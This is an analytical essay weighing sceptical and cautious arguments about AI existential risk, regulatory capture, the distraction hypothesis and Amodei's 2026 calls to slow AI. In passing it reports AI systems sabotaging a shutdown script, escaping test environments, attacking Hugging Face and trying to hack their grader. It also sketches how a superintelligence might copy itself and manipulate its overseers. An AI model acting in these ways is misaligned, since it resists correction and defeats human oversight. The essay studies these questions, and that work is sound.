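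Deutsch expects upbringing to work because, by his estimate, at most one child in 100 million grows up to be a serious danger to society. That would be about 80 people alive today. Billions of others who are roughly as capable keep those 80 in check, but people could not restrain a mind that thought thousands of times faster. Other AGIs might be able to, if most of them were decent.

Häggström rejects the comparison of alignment with slavery because it would also apply to parents who try to raise children who share their values, and nobody says that a successful upbringing enslaves the child. Deutsch would answer that a child stays free to reject what it has learned, and he writes that nobody can prove from an AGI's initial state what it will never think. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this second claim and treat it as a reason not to build an AGI.

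### Intelligence as a single quantity

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A calculator surpasses people at arithmetic, and a squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts. Pinker told Walker much the same. He regards intelligence as a gadget that solves certain problems in certain settings, and thinks people mistake it for a magic substance, of which Einstein had more than an ordinary person and a computer could have more still. He considered it fruitless to try to get one system to do everything, because specialised devices are so much more efficient. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, argued in 2025 that people who predict a takeover assume machine intelligence has no limit, attribute human drives to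 machines and mistake skill at calculation for power over the physical world.

Kelly is probably right that no single scale of intelligence exists, but the prediction does not depend on one. A country with a better army, navy and air force than its neighbour is stronger, even if nobody can measure strength with a single number. In the same way, an AI that surpassed people at planning, hacking, persuasion and research would be dangerous, even if it was worse than some animals at other tasks. Its ability would not have to be unlimited either. Chess programs cannot improve forever, but they still beat every human player.

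Deutsch gave Pinker a practical reason to expect general systems. Washing machines once had custom-built electronics, but manufacturers found it cheaper to program a universal chip. AI has developed in much the same way. Companies now sell one model for writing, programming and mathematics, and the models whose hacking alarmed Washington in the spring of 2026 were also general.

Pinker and Deutsch agreed that a runaway explosion of intelligence is implausible, because an AI would have to run experiments to cure a disease or design better hardware. A clinical trial would still take time, however fast the AI could think.

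### The mathematics of 2026

In about eighteen months, machines did several things they had been thought unable to do. Fortune (2026) dates the start of these results to mid-2025, when models first solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, using ideas from algebraic number theory. Physics World quotes the number theorist Arul Shankar as saying such models can have "original ingenious ideas", though other mathematicians were more cautious.

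In August 2026, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* still judged AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". One of its examples was Claude's attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

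After these results, the objection that AI can only rearrange what people already know no longer holds, at least in mathematics. Nor does the claim that it is too early to think about safety, because by the summer of 2026 researchers had real escapes from test environments to study. Deutsch told Walker that an AGI safety researcher was like a starship safety researcher, who cannot know what technology the ships will use. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of such objections by two writers who reject them, quotes the computer scientist Michael Littman comparing safety work to designing airbags before anyone had thought of cars.

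The proof bears on Deutsch's claim that AI mathematicians will never use arguments that people are inherently unable to understand, but not on the limit set by experiments, because mathematics requires almost none. A person who read one line every ten seconds for 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to finish the original proof. Five days later a 76,000-line version appeared, which the same reader could finish in about five weeks. So Deutsch may well be right about what people can eventually understand. But in a conflict with a machine they would not have 24 years, which was Häggström's point.

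Deutsch can also reply that Claude is not an AGI. *Knowledge Creation and AI*, by Siskin, summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that progress in AI is not progress in AGI. The Decoder reports that he accepts a test proposed by Sam Altman. If a future model solved the problem of quantum gravity and explained why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it, Deutsch would count that as convincing evidence of AGI. The Riemann proof falls short because people had chosen the problem long before. Alpöge also guided the approach until, in words the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

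Others make a similar distinction. In *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?*, Aschieri distinguishes analytic intelligence, which solves problems by modifying known concepts, from synthetic intelligence, which creates new concepts of general value. In Aschieri's view, AI now has the first kind in abundance. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, conceded that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics".

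This reply preserves Deutsch's definition but undermines his reassurance. If a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis without being a person, a system might also plan, deceive and break into computers without being one. People could not count on reasoning with it or winning its loyalty by giving it rights. Nor could they count on it getting stuck, since training towards checkable goals has enabled these models to overcome difficulties that had defeated mathematicians for more than 150 years.

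### Goals read into machines

Pinker's other objection concerns motive, and better mathematics does not weaken it. He asked Deutsch why a powerful computer should care whether it was a slave. A system's goals are separate from its ability to calculate, as David Hume argued about human reason, so a machine could aim to find cures or compose melodies and never want freedom. Deutsch answered that a machine cannot be both creative and obedient, because nobody knows in advance which ideas a problem will require. Pinker granted that the machine might need unlimited knowledge but saw no reason why it would need unlimited goals.

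Bostrom and MIRI begin from the same premise as Pinker, that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Pinker infers that engineers can give a machine harmless goals, while MIRI infers that a brilliant machine may have terrible ones, because they disagree about whether engineers can choose the goals. Pinker treats safety as part of building something well, just as keeping a bicycle tyre from blowing out is part of making it hold air. The analogy fits tyres because their makers specify the material and shape, but the makers of a neural network specify a training process and then have to find out what it has produced.

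Pinker and Mueller are right that it is a mistake to expect machines to want power because humans do, but MIRI's argument that power is useful for almost any goal does not depend on that mistake. The evidence so far is mixed. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions stated clearly that shutdown took priority over the task. The model seems to have been trying to finish its task, which fits the argument about useful subgoals better than it fits a wish to live. Its compliance with a clear order supports Pinker, though an order helps only while the system still follows it. Nobody has yet shown that a deployed model holds a lasting goal of its own against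 its makers' wishes, so the objection still stands against anyone who treats such goals as established.

### Chances to intervene

Many sceptics think that people would stop a dangerous machine long before it could kill them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets this out as a formal argument. On this argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it reach weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. They could intervene at each checkpoint, so they could prevent the catastrophe.

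The argument has well-known supporters. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and three co-authors wrote in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for its power and chips, much as people depend on plants for oxygen, and would therefore try to preserve humanity. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of what malicious people might do with it.

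Swoboda and colleagues divide the checkpoints into those before and those after the machine exists, and have little faith in the later ones. They argue that a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, copy itself to other sites and manipulate the people meant to watch it. It could also make itself so necessary to power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. The argument is convincing if the machine has all those abilities, but they follow from defining superintelligence as far better than people at nearly everything. A weaker system might have only some of them, and people would presumably meet weaker systems first.

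The AI researcher Rohin Shah, quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, shares Alexander's expectation that people will be able to learn from early failures short of extinction. Shah put the chance that things would go well by default at about 90%. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nobody knows how fast AI will improve or how a system might fail. A related objection is that a catastrophe requires a long series of conditions, any of which might not be met. The two writers reply that AI is already harmful. This doesn't answer the objection, because a biased hiring program is no evidence that every condition will be met.

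Intervention before the machine exists would work if people recognised that they were about to build something dangerous and agreed not to build it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both, because models gain abilities their makers did not foresee and no laboratory joined the pause proposed in 2023. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised that proposal, but the facts about it are not in dispute.

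Events in 2026 gave some support to each side. OpenAI's escaped agents were an early failure of the kind Shah described, and companies and governments did respond. But outsiders learned of the first escapes about two months late, and September's calls for a slowdown produced no agreement. People have therefore been better at recognizing the problem than at cooperating on it. The later checkpoints remain largely untested. Richards and his co-authors are right that machines depend on people, who still make the chips and run the power stations. But this dependence doesn't give people control, because a machine with money can pay them to do what it needs.

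The argument also gives no reason to think that people will prevent a catastrophe. It shows only that they can, which MIRI accepts. Pinker's "don't build one" is MIRI's policy too, but he offers it as a reason to worry less, while Yudkowsky and Soares worry because companies are trying to build one.

### The cost of delay

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in "Why AI Will Save the World" (2023) that AI would greatly speed up progress in medicine, science and the economy. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), he wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths a form of murder. Effective accelerationists, a loose online movement that began in 2022, go further and treat the growth of intelligence as good in itself, whether or not that intelligence stays human. Deutsch argues for speed more carefully, on the grounds that ignorance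 leaves people exposed to asteroids and pandemics.

Andreessen also thinks the prediction is false, and dismisses the idea of a machine with murderous motives as superstition. But the argument from delay does not depend on the prediction being false. Someone could accept a 5% chance of extinction and still want to continue developing AI because of the lives it would save.

Whether a delay is justified depends heavily on the probabilities. About 60 million people die each year. If a superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths from its first day, an assumption very generous to Andreessen, a one-year delay would mean 60 million preventable deaths, or about 0.7% of the 8.3 billion people alive. If every life counts equally and future generations are not counted, the delay is justified when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Christiano, who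 put the chance of a takeover within three years at 15%, could easily believe that a year of safety work would lower the risk by that much. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1% should reject the delay, since it could not reduce the risk by more than that.

Bostrom has reached very different answers about delay depending on whose lives he counts. In a 2003 paper, "Astronomical Waste", he counted everyone who might live in the future and calculated that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. In a 2026 working paper on the best time to build superintelligence, he counted only people now alive. Without superintelligence they will all eventually die, so he compared building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness and found that moving quickly was often worth even a high risk. He still favoured a brief pause before full deployment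 in many cases. If only people now alive count, a permanent ban looks far worse than a pause of a few years.

The progress of 2026 makes Andreessen's promises more believable than they were in 2023, because a machine that can settle the Riemann hypothesis might help to cure diseases. The same progress also makes the system that MIRI fears more believable. If the need to run experiments limits how fast a machine could learn to overpower people, as Pinker and Deutsch argue, it also limits how fast the machine could learn to cure diseases. A new drug would still have to go through clinical trials, so a year's delay in building superintelligence would lead to fewer than 60 million extra deaths. Hospitals and laboratories could also keep using their current AI, unless the delay applied to that as well.

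## The case that talk of extinction serves the AI companies

Pinker and Deutsch dispute the prediction of catastrophe, while other critics argue that AI companies benefit when people believe it. The companies could benefit without lying or conspiring. A company that warns that its product could end humanity also implies to investors that the product is the most powerful in history, and to governments that its own engineers understand the danger best. People thinking about extinction may also pay less attention to what AI is already doing.

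O'Sullivan makes this case most fully in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*. He argues that the makers of AI have cast themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and power in few hands. Meanwhile, he says, the public forgets warehouse workers whose movements are dictated by algorithms. Ball adds that Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond most people's understanding, so journalists assume the makers know best.

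The case contains three claims that need different evidence. If the warnings advertise the product, investors or customers should spend more because of them. If the warnings help established companies shape regulation, lobbying records and the resulting laws should show it. If the warnings hide present harms, individuals, newsrooms or legislatures should give those harms less attention as a result.

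The critics also disagree about motive. In their book *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accept that some people who sign statements on extinction are sincere. According to Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, they think others are running a con, some, like Musk and Altman, to attract investment and some to get money for their own research centres. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, calls the warnings part of the sale, "intentional or not", and accepts that the danger may also be real. Coxon's insistence that his warning was no marketing stunt answers Bender and Hanna's accusation better than it answers Serazio's, which doesn't depend on intent.

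### Criti-hype

Critics often call these warnings "criti-hype", a word coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour quotes Vinsel's definition, "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Someone who writes criti-hype accepts the seller's description of a product, objects to what such a product would do, and so spreads the description.

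*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, denies that emotion-recognition software can read emotions reliably. It gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who feared in 2021 that the software would help governments identify dissidents in public places with great accuracy. That fear might lead lawmakers to stop the police from using the software at protests. But a ban limited to protests would leave employers free to reject job applicants on the basis of the software's guesses, and would imply that the guesses were accurate.

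Vinsel's definition of criti-hype covers outside critics who believe too much of what sellers tell them. By 2026 some writers were applying the word to the sellers themselves. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, Jones (2026) defines it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech", which adds an accusation about motive.

In both senses, the objection depends on the product being weaker than the seller claims. A critic who accurately describes what a product can do is not spreading hype, even if the seller likes the description. The objection is therefore strong when applied to emotion recognition but much weaker when applied to the AI models of 2026. Jones lists loss of control among the industry's constant fears and writes that none of them has come true, but the article appeared in October, after OpenAI's models had escaped and attacked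 Hugging Face.

### The warning as an advertisement

Bender told National Geographic that when companies say "AI" they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). Investment did grow alongside the warnings. Swoboda and colleagues cite a nearly eightfold rise in funding for generative AI between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that the warnings caused it. The simpler explanation is that the release of ChatGPT both attracted the money and alarmed people. O'Sullivan thinks Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI because of the promise of humanity's last invention. Microsoft also had an ordinary commercial reason, since it has built OpenAI's models into many of its products.

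September 2026 is a better test, because the alarm came suddenly. AI shares fell, as Lennard (2026) acknowledges in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. They should have risen if investors had taken the warnings mainly as proof of a powerful product. Anthropic still raised over $81 billion in its share sale two months later, so investors evidently tolerated the warnings, but the sale does not show that they paid more because of them.

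The companies' paid advertising also gives the claim little support. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. In some, AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. Religion News Service describes one exception, a Super Bowl commercial in which the actor Chris Hemsworth fears that Amazon's Alexa+ will murder him and is shown being killed by it in several ways. Amazon probably expected viewers to find the fear ridiculous, in which case it was making fun of the warnings, but it may have wanted to make its assistant look powerful.

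A company that regarded its employees' fears as good publicity would let them voice them. Swoboda and colleagues point to a 2024 whistleblower complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which alleged that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped employees from alerting regulators to safety risks.

Many people who warn of catastrophe from AI have nothing to gain from a higher share price. Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Coxon resigned before any of his Anthropic shares vested. Yudkowsky and Krueger built their careers outside the big AI companies. Bender and Hanna reply that a research centre needs money too, and name Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, as someone who gains in this way. That is a fair reason for caution, but it also applies to critics who sell books. Bender and Hanna go too far when they write "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster" and claim that nearly all "Doomers"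 regard AI development as a net good. MIRI, the best-known source of such predictions, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence worldwide.

The science writer Adam Becker, quoted by Religion News Service, argues that people who predict extinction, even sincerely, serve the same interests as those who promise salvation. The best evidence for this comes from the companies' history. Seymour notes that OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 as a rival to DeepMind partly because they feared AI. They reasoned that careless people would build the technology if careful people did not. The warnings therefore helped the industry by persuading some talented and wealthy people that they had a duty to join it.

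Warnings of extinction may not win over ordinary customers. AI is unpopular, as Serazio notes, and the public has little trust in AI executives. Jones thinks repeated alarms have made people more suspicious of these executives.

### The warning as a way to shape the rules

Economists have a standard explanation of why a company might ask for regulation. George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often benefit from strict rules, such as licences, because the rules keep newcomers out. This is the classic form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes public rules to its own advantage. Sincere campaigners can help such firms without meaning to. In the story behind the "Bootleggers and Baptists" theory, Baptists campaigned on moral grounds for a ban on Sunday liquor sales, and bootleggers profited from the ban. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington,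 compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists.

The law paper *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that AI is especially open to regulatory capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know much more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Lawmakers who rush to protect the public may therefore end up serving the industry. Horgan, in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, compares the heads of AI companies to mobsters setting up a protection racket. The comparison fits an executive who describes a terrible danger and then says that responsible companies must build the technology first, but not Yudkowsky, who wants nobody to build it.

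The AI industry lobbies hard. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023. Industry hired 85% of them. In 2023, 77% of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. These figures show how much access the companies had, but not what they asked for.

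Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts from universities, government and civil society. Most feared that companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One said that developers had not yet made enough commercial progress to have a position worth defending, a reason that no longer holds in 2026. The other thought that legal barriers hardly mattered in a business where a single training run could cost a billion dollars. A different expert suggested that a large company might want the law to require its existing practices, so that only its competitors would face new costs.

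The experts also said that companies tell policymakers that regulation would help China win an arms race, that safety conflicts with innovation, and that open-source models drive economic growth. Wei and colleagues add that many firms support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, found a similar emphasis in 100 news articles about AI regulation, 75 of them from Reuters. The most frequent arguments on the industry's side were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Deciding what counts as capture took a good deal of judgement, and the two people who read each article initially agreed on the full list of tactics in only 21 of the 100. They settled the rest by discussion. The researchers also report that the investment firm Andreessen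 Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped set up a political fund with tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies".

This evidence fits O'Sullivan's complaint about weak regulation better than R Street's fear of too much regulation, but it does not show that talk of extinction produced the weak rules. The companies' usual arguments make regulation sound costly, whereas a warning of extinction makes it sound urgent. SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI and Meta opposed, had a spending threshold that would have exempted most newcomers. President Biden's 2023 executive order also placed its firmest duties on the makers of very large models, which O'Sullivan objects to. That may have been the wrong priority, but thresholds like these are a poor way to keep small competitors out.

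The White House accord of September 2026 fits the claim better, because three weeks of alarm produced only voluntary commitments. Some of the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had worried that such commitments could set the agenda for later laws. But the companies had asked for stronger rules than they got.

### The distraction hypothesis

The distraction hypothesis holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does now. Bender and Hanna made this claim in their 2023 Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they listed were wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination. Marcus does not object to studying AI's risks, but he also thinks that constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse. Lennard finds the timing of AI executives'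 calls for a slowdown suspicious, because people across the political spectrum were starting to unite against data centres and AI in classrooms.

Swoboda and colleagues break down the hypothesis that talk of extinction distracts from present harms into two premises. The first is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, leads executives who favour self-regulation to dominate policy debates, leads companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future systems. The second is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, the researchers ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

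They find little support for any of the four. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. AI companies do discuss present harms when their reputations are at stake. In February 2024, for example, Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. Governor Newsom signed bills against deepfakes in the same year he vetoed SB 1047. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses.

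Swoboda and colleagues also deny that attention is a fixed quantity, since someone alarmed about future AI may want stricter rules for existing AI too. They cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown as talk of extinction increased. They accept that some competition is possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean up their training data, which a regulator worried about an AI takeover might consider useless.

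This analysis argues convincingly that talk of extinction need not distract from present harms. It is less convincing on whether such talk has done so in practice, because the evidence stops in 2024 and consists largely of single cases. One apology for a faulty product does not show what companies usually talk about. A law can also mention a present harm without doing much about it, which is O'Sullivan's complaint about Biden's order.

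### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the hypothesis on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses, which means they recorded them before collecting the data and could not choose them to fit the results.

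Each participant in the three main treatment groups read five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about its immediate risks, and the third only about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

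Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the study, they judged whether AI was capable of causing each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how large its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how many points the existential-risk headlines moved the ratings. The figure in brackets is the P value, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. A low value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large, and researchers usually require a value below 0.05.

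| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, on a longer scale (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, on a longer scale (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
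| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven estimates rose instead, though only one rise was statistically significant. In Study 3, participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and thought AI more capable of causing them. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

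The exception is the impact of immediate harm in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 did not repeat the result, but its published figures imply a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a small distraction effect remains possible. Chance does not easily explain the gap between the two estimates. Differences between the studies may have contributed to it, since half the participants in Study 2 were British, and each participant in that study rated only one statement of each kind, while those in Study 3 rated them all.

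The experiments show that reading a few alarming headlines does not consistently make people care less about present harms. They do not show what months of such headlines would do, because participants saw them once and answered in the same survey. The rating scales also let people worry more about everything at once, whereas editors have limited space on the front page and legislative committees have limited days for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects political agendas, funding and regulators.

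The evidence about newsrooms is indirect. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of AI coverage in the New York Times in which 67% of the quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society. The newspaper presented people in the industry as experts and their critics as sceptics. This supports Ball's complaint about who gets to define the subject, but companies could dominate the news even if they talked only about productivity. An expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues described a distraction unrelated to extinction, saying that policymakers were so busy with AI that generates text and images that they overlooked the use of AI by the police and the military.

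Anger over data centres had been growing for months before Coxon's post and probably helped it to spread, so the events of 2026 also do not fit the claim that talk of extinction simply distracts people from present harms. A fair test of that claim would compare the news coverage, hearings and research grants devoted to present harms before and after September 2026.

### What a speaker's interest does to a warning

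A speaker's interest matters when listeners have to rely on the speaker's word. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a serious danger is real, then hears a warning from an independent expert who would warn 80% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it were not. The listener should raise the estimate to about 31%. An executive who profits from sounding important might also warn 80% of the time if the danger were real, but 60% of the time if it were not. That warning should raise the estimate only to about 13%. The executive's interest makes the warning very weak evidence, but it is no reason to lower the estimate below 10%.

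For the same reason, speakers should disclose their interests, whichever side they take. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examines an article by 17 researchers that called for AI policy to follow scientific evidence. Five of the 17 had business ties that the article did not disclose, including a vice president at Meta and co-founders of several AI companies. The paper warns that companies in other industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. A reader who discounts Altman's warnings because he runs an AI company should also discount reassurance from people in similar positions.

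None of this refutes an argument that readers can check for themselves. A locksmith who says a lock is easy to pick may want to sell a new one, but the customer can ask to see it picked. A percentage such as Hubinger's is harder to check because it rests largely on personal judgement, so readers have to decide how far to trust that judgement.

Seymour does address the argument itself. He writes that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, because it is a fixed function that computes an output each time someone runs it. In his view, researchers who speak of its "goals" are only describing regularities in what it does. He thinks people who predict catastrophe mistake these regularities for real causes that could generate further goals, such as staying switched on.

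This is a reasonable warning against attributing a mind to a machine, but the prediction depends only on how the machine behaves. A guided missile has no inner life, yet it will follow an aircraft that turns to escape. A company can run a model repeatedly, with a memory and access to other computers, so that it carries out a plan over several days. If such a system copied itself to another server because its training had made that step likely, its operators would have just as much trouble shutting it down as if it had wanted to survive.

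## The case for warning of danger without predicting doom

Some people take the danger from AI seriously and still object to the way Yudkowsky and Soares talk about it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, believes AI could destroy humanity but wants people to discuss the risk soberly. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call that outcome speculative and would rather prepare for many kinds of harm. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions, thinks superintelligence gets too much attention. All of them want governments to do more about AI risk.

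### Amodei's essays of 2026

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, set three rules for discussing AI risk: avoid "doomerism", acknowledge uncertainty and intervene "as surgically as possible". By doomerism he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices attracted the most attention, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and demanding extreme action without the evidence to justify it. In his account, a backlash followed, and by 2026 politicians were thinking mostly about AI's opportunities, although the danger was considerably closer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay, published on 26 January, more for its remedies than for its warnings.

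On misalignment, Amodei rejected both the view that a trained AI cannot turn on people and the view that it must. He thought that people who held the second view mistook a vague argument about incentives for a proof. That argument assumes that an AI single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. His own concern rested on a looser argument, that models behave strangely for many reasons, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and purposeful, and that some of it will be destructive, on a larger scale as models become more capable. For example, a model might learn rebellion from science fiction, or conclude that it was playing a video game in which it had to defeat everyone else. Amodei called misalignment "a real risk with a measurable probability of happening", but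 did not accept that first principles showed it to be probable.

His tone is not always sober. He begins the essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, imagines other species facing the same test on thousands of worlds, and writes that humanity may "succumb to slavery and destruction".

In January Amodei also called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw room only for "a slight moderation", which democracies could manage if they kept advanced chips from their rivals. In June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. By September Amodei had moved much further towards slowing AI, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" (Amodei, 2026).

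Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents had also gone after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could hardly deceive anyone or act on their own, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thought that with the models of 2026, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

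Under his plan, each company would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

This change of mind is consistent with what Amodei wrote in January, that stronger evidence of imminent danger might justify much more significant action. But his two reasons, faster progress and an escaped group of agents, explain only why slowing down had become more desirable. In January he had objected that other countries would not stop, and neither development makes them more likely to do so. Amodei came to support a slowdown less than eight months after dismissing one, which also shows that how extreme a demand sounds is a poor basis for judging it.

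In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI could improve itself. He also objected to people who picture building AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds of disaster. In his view, the odds depend on what developers and governments do, and the right choices can make the risks very small. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and has to believe it because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy of building the technology to set an example. Mowshowitz still supported several of Amodei's proposals, including letting American states pass stricter laws.

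### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor argue instead, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that it will change society at the speed of earlier inventions. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean that AI will have small effects. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that it does not mean "mundane or predictable" either.

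They expect this to take decades because a new AI method has no economic effect by itself. Somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. Electric generators made little difference to productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around the production line. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

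Where mistakes can do serious harm, adoption is slower still. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. The tool was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help predict the illness before a doctor suspects it.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because they think research may show that the risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers early in 2025 gave a chance of about 2% of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was either zero or 100%, and further measurements settled the question. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement can settle whether it will happen. The two researchers doubt that anyone would give important decisions to a machine that takes orders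 too literally. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, and its owners would then switch it off and redesign it.

The Hugging Face attack supports part of this argument because it was an early failure that did little damage. But Narayanan and Kapoor also expected risks to come mainly from the use of AI rather than its development, and these agents attacked another company's computers while OpenAI was still testing them.

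### Why they prefer resilience

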